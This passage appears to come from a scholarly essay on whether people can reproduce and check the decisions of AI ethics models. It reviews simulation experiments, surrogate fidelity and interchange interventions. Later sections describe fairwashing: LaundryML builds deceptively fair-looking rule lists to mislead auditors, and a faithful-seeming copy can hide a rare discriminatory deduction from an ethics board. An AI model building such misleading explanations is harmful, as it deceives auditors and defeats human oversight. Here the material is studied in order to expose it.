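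Liao and colleagues describe a robot for elderly people that assigns its own scores. It starts from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "the patient has refused medication". A decision tree, learned from examples that the project's ethicist provided, uses these to score six actions on seven duties, and a principle with ten clauses then ranks the actions. When a patient refuses a medicine after a reminder, the robot can either warn the patient that it will notify an overseer or notify the overseer at once. The two actions have the same scores except on respect for autonomy, where warning gets −1 and notifying gets −2, so the robot warns first. A person with both the tree and the clauses could work from the perceptions to the action, but could not start without the tree, which supplies the scores that the clauses use.

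The meaning of the scores is a harder problem. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan uses GenEth to illustrate his argument that programmers can specify moral terms in three ways, all of which go wrong. If they define the terms strictly, the machine will act mechanically and often in ways that most people reject. If they leave room for interpretation, people disagree about the right interpretation and the machine may find loopholes. If they let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour, it may reproduce human failings and behave unpredictably.

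The drive to the hospital shows how each option would affect someone trying to reproduce a decision. The car might count any trip as an emergency if the navigation system is set for a hospital. Anyone could apply that definition, but it would also excuse a nurse who is late for work. Defining an emergency as a case where "someone may come to serious harm" would exclude the nurse, but people might disagree about whether a passenger's sprained wrist counts. A person who scores harm as in the table would leave the driver in control, while one who enters 0 for both actions would apply clause 4 and have the car take over. A network trained on past verdicts would give the same score each time, but nobody could work out the score by hand.

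Arvan's objection is strongest for duties like preventing harm and respecting autonomy. A strict definition of staying in lane or keeping to the speed limit loses very little, because a sensor can measure both. He thinks people handle vaguer terms like "harm" and "autonomy" by imagining different pasts and futures and renegotiating what morality requires, and that AI systems could do the same. If he is right, a written copy of a policy would go out of date whenever people renegotiated one of its terms.

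### Principles that take too long to carry out

A moral principle can have clear terms, fit in one sentence and still be impossible to follow. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces this problem using the example of a salad bar. If the taste of a salad depends on how its ingredients combine, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients give $2^{30}-1=1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ salads, and a person who could judge one per second would need about 34 years to judge them all.

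A hospital would face the same problem if it adopted the principle "treat the group of patients whose treatment together does the most good". The benefit of treating a mother may depend on whether her child also recovers, so the hospital can't just add up the benefits for each patient. With 30 patients and no limit on the size of the group, a person who spent ten seconds on each possible group would need 340 years to check them all. Like Monte Carlo tree search, the principle passes the test of simulation after study but fails the test of step-by-step simulation.

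Computers run into the same limit with somewhat more patients. A computer that checks a billion groups per second needs about a second for 30 patients, but about 37 years for 60. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in planning sequences of actions, inferring causes, applying general rules and learning from examples, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". These results describe the worst case, and practical limits can make a problem much easier. If the hospital can treat only three of the 30 patients, there are 4,060 possible groups, which a person could work through in about 11 hours.

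When a program can't run the full search, it has to take a shortcut. It might treat everyone whose individual benefit exceeds some threshold, which requires only 30 checks but can miss the best group. A person who knows only the hospital's official principle will then fail to reproduce the program's decisions, because the program follows the shortcut instead.

Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences have long distinguished between a standard and a guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard defines what makes an act right, while a guide helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a standard of success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better guidance for an investor. Simulatability concerns the guide a system actually uses, and knowing the standard may not help much in predicting the decisions that guide will lead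 to.

### Keeping the moral reasons in a separate module

Some recent designs express only an agent's moral reasons as rules and leave the rest of its behaviour to an opaque model. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It has one rule to rescue people in the water and another not to push people off the bridge, and it can rank the two for cases where it can't obey both. If the rescue rule ranks higher, the agent may push someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz regards that as arguably sound reasoning, but many people would object, and they can see the issue from the two rules and their ranking without watching the agent.

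The agent learns its rules from a judge who tells it, case by case, which reason it overlooked. In the experiments, the judge was a rule-based program, so there was certain to be a short set of rules for the agent to find. Human judges' decisions might not follow such a short set of rules.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the approach to agents of almost any kind. Their design has three parts. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module (which may be a large language model) chooses a specific action, and a guard tries to block it if it isn't of a permitted type. They illustrate this with an imagined AI therapist, whose moral module starts with two rules:

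- If information is private, protect it.
- If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This takes priority over privacy.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the module has the therapist protect it, and the therapist does nothing. A human overseer objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module then adds a third rule, to report such risks, and ranks it above privacy.

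Now the patient sends the same message but adds "please do not intervene". A person can work through the three rules in under a minute. The other two rules override privacy but conflict with each other, and neither outranks the other. The module therefore permits either reporting the risk or leaving the patient alone, and the decision-making module chooses between them. The person can work out the options by hand, but the opaque model makes the choice that matters most. The person also has to trust the system's interpretation of the message.

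Jahn and colleagues expect that what counts as a reason in one context will typically count as one in others, even if other reasons sometimes override it. Dancy would disagree, and the rules are likely to be short only if he is mostly wrong. Proof-of-concept versions exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, but they have not yet been tested with human overseers. An overseer could settle the therapist's dilemma by ranking the duty to report above the patient's wishes. Anyone could then derive the answer by hand, but it would be the same for every patient who asked to be left alone, however good their reasons.

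## How well do people reproduce a model's decisions in experiments?

When researchers asked ordinary people to work out the output of small models, many got it wrong, even with five inputs or fewer. The earlier estimates of working time assumed a patient clerk who takes ten seconds a step and almost never makes a mistake.

### Running small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online to run three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The data were made up and the inputs were named with letters, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with one multiplication per line. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked what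 the model would output. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

Half the right answers were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so guessing would score about 50% on either task. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both |
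|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Weighted sum | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores overstate how many people could run the models, because people can guess correctly. If everyone either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, only about 54% of people ran the tree, 27% the weighted sum and 20% the network. On the "what if" question, the score for the network could not be distinguished from guessing. The difference between the scores for running the sum and running the network could also be due to chance, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

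Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. Each question in a tree takes three operations (fetching a number, comparing it, and checking whether the branch has ended). An answer five questions down takes 17 operations in total, and one ten questions down takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and they took noticeably longer on the network than on the other models, more than 30 minutes in some cases. For trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but the other two models showed no clear trend.

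Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. But they tested no trees or sums of that size, so the difficulty may have come from the networks rather than the length of the calculation. Earlier experiments they cite also leave the effect of length unclear. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2018), Lage and colleagues tested 900 people and found that more complex sets of rules took longer to use but did not clearly cause more errors.

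Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score. Such a lawyer would presumably take more care than a participant paid $3.50 for the whole survey, and some participants may never have understood the worksheet. Even so, the results suggest that the 22-weight model of the Moral Machine data is harder for people to work through than the estimate of ten seconds per weight implied.

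### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can work out a model's answer also notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the weights and others did not. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

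The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without any model. Those with a model looked at twelve New York apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw two weights came closest to the model's predictions. People who saw eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw none. A hospital that publishes a formula with eight weights may therefore leave patients less able to anticipate its decisions at a glance than if it had published nothing, although patients could still work through the formula by hand, given enough time.

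The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who were shown a model.

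The other experiments looked for the reason:

- With 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the result was much the same.
- With 1,000 participants who wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they met the model, the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared.
- With 800 participants, half of whom saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms, the disadvantage returned for those without the warning. Among those with it, there was no significant difference.

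Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment. People who saw no weights seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed too low when predicting its output. They simulated the model less accurately than people who saw the weights, but judged the price more accurately themselves.

Something similar could happen with the kidney rule if a typist entered Anna's expected gain as 140 years instead of 14. A person who subtracts 11 from 140 and gives her the kidney has simulated the rule perfectly, but has missed an error that someone thinking about the patients would have caught. The experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model, and doctors may behave differently. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who can reproduce a decision will also catch its errors.

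### Which explanations help people predict?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations of a model's individual decisions help people predict its other decisions. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal details to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students never ran the networks, so the study tested only prediction.

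In one task, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other task, they saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Before seeing explanations, they were right 69.7% of the time on new inputs and 63.1% on altered ones. The table gives the change in accuracy with explanations, in percentage points.

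| Explanation | What it shows | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | a simple weighted sum that imitates the network near this input | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | a condition under which the output will probably stay the same | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | the most similar known case | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | step-by-step changes that would flip the output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
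| Composite | a combination of all four | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are about 8 to 12 points, so only one of these ten changes is statistically significant, the 9.5 points for prototypes on altered inputs. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by dataset instead, LIME gained 11.3 points on the income data and no other change was significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, so the evidence that any of the explanations worked is weak.

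An explanation can be correct and still not help people predict a model's output. In one case, the network rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the condition no longer applied and people couldn't use it to predict the new output. Similarly, if a patient learns that she got a kidney "because the gain was over five years", she can't tell from that explanation whether she would still get it if her expected gain fell to four.

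The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated explanations higher, though the data can't rule out a modest link. Asking a hospital's ethics board whether it finds a copy helpful is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well the board can predict the model's decisions.

Researchers still use these tasks, now often with language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses prediction on altered inputs to compare two kinds of explanation. The percentages from 2020 concern older networks and explanations, but Hase and Bansal's precautions remain useful. One was to choose cases so that the network was wrong half of the time. Otherwise, a student who ignored the network and just judged the film review would have scored well.

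### When the participant gives her own verdict

A moral test has no true labels to balance in this way, but participants have their own opinions. Suppose a participant predicts a kidney model's choices for 100 pairs of patients and gets 88 right. She had earlier chosen a patient from each pair herself, and her choice matched the model's in 85 pairs. She predicts the model's choice correctly for 84 of those 85 pairs, but for only 4 of the other 15.

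If she had just repeated her own verdicts, she would have scored 85 without knowing anything about the model. On the 15 pairs where she and the model disagreed, she predicted her own choice 11 times and was right 4 times, which is fewer than expected from random guessing. Only these 15 pairs can distinguish someone who knows how the model decides from someone who assumes that it makes the same choices she does.

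The other 85 still have a use, because they catch a person who always predicts the opposite of her own verdict and so gets all 15 disagreements right. Let $h$ be the share of agreement cases she predicts correctly and $d$ the share of disagreement cases. A simple score that neither trick can raise is

$$J=h+d-1.$$

It has the same form as Youden's index, a measure of how well a medical test separates the sick from the healthy. For this participant it is $84/85+4/15-1\approx0.25$.

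| Strategy | Of 85 agreements | Of 15 disagreements | Total | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always her own verdict | 85 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Always the opposite | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| A coin toss, on average | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 | 0 |
| The participant | 84 | 4 | 88 | 0.25 |
| Following a copy with 92% fidelity (one possible split) | 82 | 10 | 92 | 0.63 |
| Following the model itself | 85 | 15 | 100 | 1 |

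The participant and the person with the copy are only four points apart in total, but far apart on $J$. The participant does know a little about the model, since she departed from her own verdict five times and was right four times.

The problem is probably common. The neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the Moral Machine data matched 76.8% of players' decisions. A typical player who had never heard of the network could therefore predict its decisions about 77% of the time by saying what she would do herself.

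People seem to expect a model to make the choice they would make themselves. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels an image-recognition network had chosen. The network was right on only 30 of the images, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. The 41 participants who saw no explanations expected it to be right in 73% of trials, presumably because they found the images easy.

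Another 46 participants saw maps that highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the network. Their predictions improved by about 14 points on the images it got wrong and became slightly worse on those it got right. Yang and colleagues propose that people start from the answer they would give, then ask how well the explanation fits the one they would have offered for each answer. Applied to Anna and Boris, with $e$ as the explanation, this gives

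$$\frac{P(\text{Boris}\mid e)}{P(\text{Anna}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{Boris})}{P(\text{Anna})}\times\frac{p(e\mid\text{Boris})}{p(e\mid\text{Anna})}.$$

Suppose the participant favours Anna and is 80% confident that the model does too. She then learns that waiting time mattered most, an explanation she would be three times as likely to give for choosing Boris as for choosing Anna. Her odds on Boris triple from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, so she still predicts Anna. The theory's predictions for the images correlated strongly with participants' answers (0.86), but participants in this experiment were not judging moral questions.

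### Expecting the machine to count lives

Participants may also have a stereotype of how machines decide. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* found that in moral dilemmas, people expected utilitarian decisions, which aim for the best total outcome, more from robots than from a human. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, one participant wrote of the robot adviser, "He only sees the end goal." *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites several studies in which people also found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human, though accepting a choice is different from expecting it.

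Someone with this stereotype will too often predict that a model saves the greater number or picks the patient with more years to gain. For example, she predicts that the kidney rule will choose Anna, but it chooses Boris. She might have chosen Boris herself but expected a computer to be colder. Her mistake would then fall among the cases where her own choice agrees with the model's, which is another reason to score those cases.

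The stereotype that machines are utilitarian can also be right by luck. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A person who believed the stereotype throughout would have become better at predicting that advice without learning anything. A test therefore needs cases where the model rejects the option with the larger total benefit and cases where it rejects the participant's own choice.

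### Predicting a robot's verdict

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), Krarup, Lindner and colleagues asked people to predict a machine's verdict on an ethical dilemma. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after removing anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30.

Participants first read the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. They then read a robot's judgement, which followed one of three principles:

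- Utilitarianism: he may pull the lever, because five saved lives are better than one.
- Deontology, here a ban on inherently bad acts: he may pull it, because pulling a lever is not inherently bad.
- Do no harm: he may not pull it, because his action would cause the one person's death.

Half of the explanations also covered the alternative of doing nothing. Each of the six groups had about 40 people. Everyone then read the bridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push a heavy man in front of the trolley. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, or neither is. They were told to set aside their own views.

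Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than the other groups did. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both allowed the man to pull the lever, so participants must have used the reasons and not just carried the verdict over. Whether the explanation also covered the alternative made no significant difference.

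This is good evidence that the explanations influenced predictions, but it doesn't show how well people predicted. Krarup and colleagues compared average ratings between groups and did not report how many individuals named the robot's actual verdict. Every group received an explanation, and a single new dilemma can't test whether anyone had learned a policy. They also argue that participants did not rely on their own moral views, because the ratings differed between groups. But that difference shows only that participants did not rely on those views alone. The deontological explanation never mentions pushing people, so participants had to decide for themselves that pushing a man is inherently bad. The robot takes this judgment from a table of values that its programmers supply, which participants did not see. If the programmers had entered a different value, a participant who understood the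 principle would still have predicted the wrong verdict.

### Designing a sound test

To test whether a copy of its kidney model lets people reproduce the model's decisions, a hospital should have participants judge several hundred pairs of patients themselves before they learn anything about the model. In a pilot study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who had seen the two-weight model on earlier apartments made estimates closer to its predictions, even for apartments whose predictions they had not yet seen. Moral opinions may shift as well. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), talking to an AI model that gave reasons led participants to try to take a more rational stance in their own moral decisions. If the hospital collected participants' own verdicts only after showing them the model, they would seem to agree with it more than they had at the start.

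A participant who agrees with the model 85% of the time will disagree with it on about 40 of 267 verdicts, which take her a little over an hour at 15 seconds each. The margin of error for her score on 40 disagreements is at most about 15 points, compared with 25 points for the 15 disagreements in the example above. The test should mix these 40 pairs with 40 on which she agrees with the model, because if she knew that every pair was a disagreement, she could just reverse her own verdict. People also change their minds between sessions, so some of her predictions will match the model only because her own opinion has changed. This raises $d$ but lowers $h$, and if she changes her mind equally often in both kinds of case, $J$ stays at zero.

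The 80 pairs should not include any that the engineer used to build the copy or that the participants study as examples. The hospital should repeat some pairs with one fact changed, such as Anna's expected gain raised from 14 years to 17. The change should alter the model's choice in about half of these cases, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, so that nobody can score well by assuming that every change matters or that none does. The hospital should also include pairs in which one patient has waited far longer than the other, since a pruned copy may have lost the original's exception for such patients.

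The time limit depends on who will use the copy. A patient's lawyer might have ten minutes per pair and be able to consult the rules, and an unanswered pair should count as wrong. In a test of simulation after study, where people work from memory, the hospital should allow plenty of time. Some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned from just 16 examples, so a low score without the rules may reflect poor memory rather than a bad copy.

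A randomly chosen control group should see the same examples of the model's decisions and have the same time to study, but not receive the copy, because people learn something from examples alone. For a similar reason, Hase and Bansal tested their students both before and after the explanations. The hospital should score every answer against both the copy and the original model, so that it can tell whether a mistake was the participant's or the engineer's. If the group with the copy averages a $J$ of 0.60 against the original and the control group averages 0.25, the copy accounts for 0.35, rather than the full 0.60 the hospital would have credited to it without a control group.

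## What does an accurate copy show about the model's reasons?

A copy can agree with the original model on nearly every decision and still omit the consideration people would object to most. Suppose the hospital's kidney model follows the two-clause rule, except that it first deducts five years from the expected gain of anyone with a record of heavy drinking. An engineer who doesn't know about the deduction builds a copy without it and compares the copy with the model on 1,000 pairs of patients.

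If Anna would gain 17 years and Boris 11, the copy gives Anna the kidney because she leads by six years. But if Anna has a drinking record, the original counts her gain as 12 years. Her lead is then only one year, so the kidney goes to Boris, who has waited longer. If Anna would gain only 14 years, Boris gets the kidney with or without the deduction for drinking.

In 940 of the pairs, either both patients have a record or neither does, so the deduction doesn't change the difference between them. In the other 60, only one patient has a record, and the deduction reverses the decision in 30 of those pairs.

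| Pairs | Number | Copy agrees with the original | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drinking record | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| Different drinking record | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

All 30 errors favor the patient with the record, because the deduction can only hurt that patient. If the copy gives that patient the kidney in 36 of the 60 pairs, the original does so in 6. An ethics board that studied the copy would think heavy drinkers win 60% of these comparisons, when they win 10%.

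Fidelity is an average over cases, so a consideration that rarely changes the decision has little effect on it. Suppose the two patients differ in some respect in a share $q$ of pairs, and that difference reverses the decision in a share $r$ of those. A copy that ignores the difference loses only $qr$ in fidelity. Here that is $0.06\times0.5$, or three percentage points. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the engineer would find about three disagreements and could easily attribute them to pruning.

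Some people would defend the deduction, but the board can't debate it and Anna can't challenge it if the only rule they have seen doesn't include it.

### Outputs, responses and internal causes

To find out whether a copy is faithful to the original's reasons, the engineer has to check both that their outputs match and that those outputs change in the same way when an input changes. If the engineer can see inside the original, they can also check whether its internal steps correspond to the copy's.

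Even perfect agreement on outputs does not show that a copy has captured the model's reasons. Suppose that every patient in the hospital's files with a drinking record also has an abnormal liver reading, and that nobody else does. A copy that deducts five years for the liver reading would match the original on all 1,000 pairs. But it would be wrong about a patient who gave up drinking years ago and whose liver has recovered, because the original would still deduct years for her drinking record.

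Changing one input at a time shows that both copies differ from the original. If the engineer deletes only the drinking record in the 60 pairs, the original changes its answer in 30 of them, while neither copy changes its answer in any. The engineer only needs to be able to query the original, but has to think of varying that input.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured these kinds of agreement between eleven language models. Researchers often study a model whose parameters are public and hope their findings also hold for a commercial model they can only query. To see when this inference is justified, Chlenski and colleagues gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the lean changed.

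They scored agreement between two models with $r^2$, which is 1 if a straight-line formula turns one model's numbers exactly into the other's and 0 if such a formula is useless. For a typical pair of models, the score was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the responses to deleted sentences. When they deleted single words instead, the score for responses fell to 0.17. Measurement noise can't explain the gap for sentences, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better.

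Similar internals were also poor evidence. Language models use numbers called attention weights to determine how much each part of a text affects the processing of the rest. These weights were very similar across the models whose internals were accessible, with a typical similarity score of 0.90. Yet one model's weights accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how another model responded to deletions.

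However, much of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the answer right. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the scores were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for responses to deletions, and the difference disappeared among questions whose correct answer was "no". When both models were right, their responses to deletions agreed better than the strength of their answers did. A copy of a moral model may similarly score well largely because both models side with the majority in easy cases.

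The models in this study were also built separately, so the figures don't show how faithful a copy trained on one particular model would be. The study's closer look at one pair is more suggestive. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, a model with public parameters, to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported its own answer, but only 47% of the time in the rest. Moral dilemmas are probably more like the harder prompts, since they usually involve several competing considerations.

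### Four criteria for a faithful copy

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set explicit standards for a copy. The models they studied receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that reproduced each model's predictions, and they counted a rule as faithful only if it met four criteria:

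1. Its predicted probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its choices match the model's with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce.
4. It still holds when the researchers intervene on the model so as to preserve only the components that the rule names.

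Two of the models had nearly the same accuracy, about 85% and 86%, but followed different rules. TabPFNv2 takes a vote among the labelled rows most similar to the new one. TabICLv2 averages all the rows with the same label and picks the label whose average is closest to the new row. When Biloš and colleagues made every row's vote in TabPFNv2 count equally, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, so the model depends on those votes. Applying either model's rule to the other's internal representations lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points.

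If a hospital used two such models to allocate kidneys, their scores would not reveal the difference between them, but the models would fail in different ways. A clerk who mislabelled a few influential past cases could corrupt the voting model's decisions, because it relies on individual cases. Biloš and colleagues used the rules to design attacks of this kind, and the predicted failures occurred. They don't claim that the rules describe everything the models compute. The rules for these two models met all four criteria on 40 and 43 of 49 data sets respectively.

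The kidney copy that omits drinking would do well on these criteria. If the original and the copy each pick the first-listed patient half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $(0.97-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.94$. The fourth criterion might not reveal the omission either. If the engineer disabled the deduction for drinking and preserved the parts that handle expected gain and waiting time, the original would still give its old answer in 970 of the 1,000 pairs. An internal test that averages over ordinary cases can miss a rare consideration, just as a comparison of outputs can.

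### Swapping part of one case into another

An interchange intervention tests whether some part of a network plays the same role as a particular step in the copy. The kidney copy first checks whether either patient leads by at least five years. Suppose the engineer suspects that one group of units in the network stores the result.

1. They choose a test pair, such as Anna and Boris, in which Anna leads by three years but Boris has waited longer. The network and the copy both choose Boris.
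2. They choose a source pair in which the first patient leads by eight years, though the second has waited longer. Both models choose the first patient.
3. They run the network on the source pair and record the values of the suspected units.
4. They run the network on Anna and Boris, overwrite those units with the recorded values and let the rest of the calculation continue.
5. They make the same swap in the copy by replacing "neither patient leads by five years" with "the first patient does". The copy now chooses Anna, although her lead is still only three years.
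6. They check whether the network also chooses Anna. They then repeat the procedure with many other pairs and count how often the network and the copy agree after a swap.

One success is weak evidence, because the units might store only the final decision. To rule this out, the engineer needs a source pair in which the first patient wins for a different reason, such as a one-year lead and a longer wait. The copy predicts that swapping in "neither patient leads by five years" will leave the kidney with Boris. If the units stored the final decision, the network would switch to Anna.

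The same procedure can reveal the drinking deduction. Anna's expected gain is now 17 years in both pairs, and the only difference is that she has a drinking record in the source pair but not in the test pair.

| Test pair | Source pair | Copy's choice after the swap | Network's choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gains 14, Boris 11 | First patient leads by 8 years | Anna | Anna |
| Anna gains 14, Boris 11 | First patient leads by 1 year and has waited longer | Boris | Boris |
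| Anna gains 17, Boris 11 | The same, but Anna has a drinking record | Anna | Boris |

In the last row, the copy calculates a lead of six years in both pairs, so the swap changes nothing. The network's units already reflect the deduction, so the swap carries over a lead of one year, and the kidney goes to Boris. The engineer can conclude that something missing from the copy affects those units.

Changing the record in the input would have been easier here. Swaps are more useful when no single input contains the consideration, as when a network infers drinking from a doctor's notes and several blood tests. But the engineer needs access to the network's internals, which a company selling the model may refuse to give. A swap can also put the network into a state that no real case would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally decides.

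### The same verdict with different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a mismatch of this sort between language models and people. They used a story about a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five language models rated the physician's moral character and motives on scales from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people.

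The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated with those of the smaller group at 0.90 to 0.95, but each correlation rests on only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated keeping quiet and going to a newspaper almost identically.

The table shows how much each rating rose or fell when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The figures for people come from the smaller group.

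| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

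People and models all rated the character of the physician who spoke up more highly. Every model also rated the physician's wish to help higher, but people did not, and they rated hostility towards colleagues somewhat higher. DeepSeek-V3 matched people's change in character rating almost exactly but differed from them by 1.75 points on the wish to help.

Hostility also had a weaker link to character ratings in four of the five models than it did among people. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, the change ranged from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. If these links are causal, rewriting the story so that the physician plainly wants to ruin a colleague would lower people's ratings of his character more than the models' ratings.

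Wu and Dreher stress that the data are correlational. The models gave all their ratings in a single reply, so nobody knows whether the motive ratings influenced the character ratings. The study shows which motives the models ascribe to the physician but does not establish what produced the models' own verdicts. A hospital would have to vary the physician's motives in the story to find out what produced them.

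*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, centers on the distinction between verdicts and reasons. The researchers define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that people need to assess competence to predict what a model will do in future and to decide how far to trust it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the paper explains why current tests don't prove competence. The university gives organ allocation as an example of a task for which people have to settle whether a model is competent before relying on it.

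Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also warn that existing evaluations may be inadequate because they focus on whether models match human judgements.

A model could perform well on kidney allocation without being competent. Suppose the clerks usually enter the more urgent patient first, and the model has learned to choose whoever comes first in the file. Its choices will look sensible until a new clerk enters patients alphabetically. An engineer might build a copy that chooses the more urgent patient, and it would closely match the model's choices on the old files. Urgency is a morally relevant reason, but the model never used it, so the copy would make the model look competent when it isn't.

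### Copies built to mislead

A company could deliberately build an accurate copy that misleads people about its model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. The paper imagines a company that fears an audit of its opaque model and shows the auditor a simple set of rules that closely matches the model but looks fairer.

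Their program, LaundryML, finds rule lists for this purpose. It records the opaque model's answers for a group of people and then searches for lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{error}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

Error is the share of answers on which the list disagrees with the model. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often the list gives a favourable answer. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how heavily unfairness and length count against a list.

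Suppose one list of rules disagrees with a model on 1% of cases and shows a gap of 40 percentage points between men and women. A second list of the same length disagrees on 3% and shows a gap of 5 points. When $\beta$ is zero, the program picks the first list. When $\beta$ is only 0.1, the first list scores $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.40=0.049$ and the second scores $0.9\times0.03+0.1\times0.05=0.032$, so the program picks the second list, which hides most of the gap even though the model still treats men and women as unequally as before.

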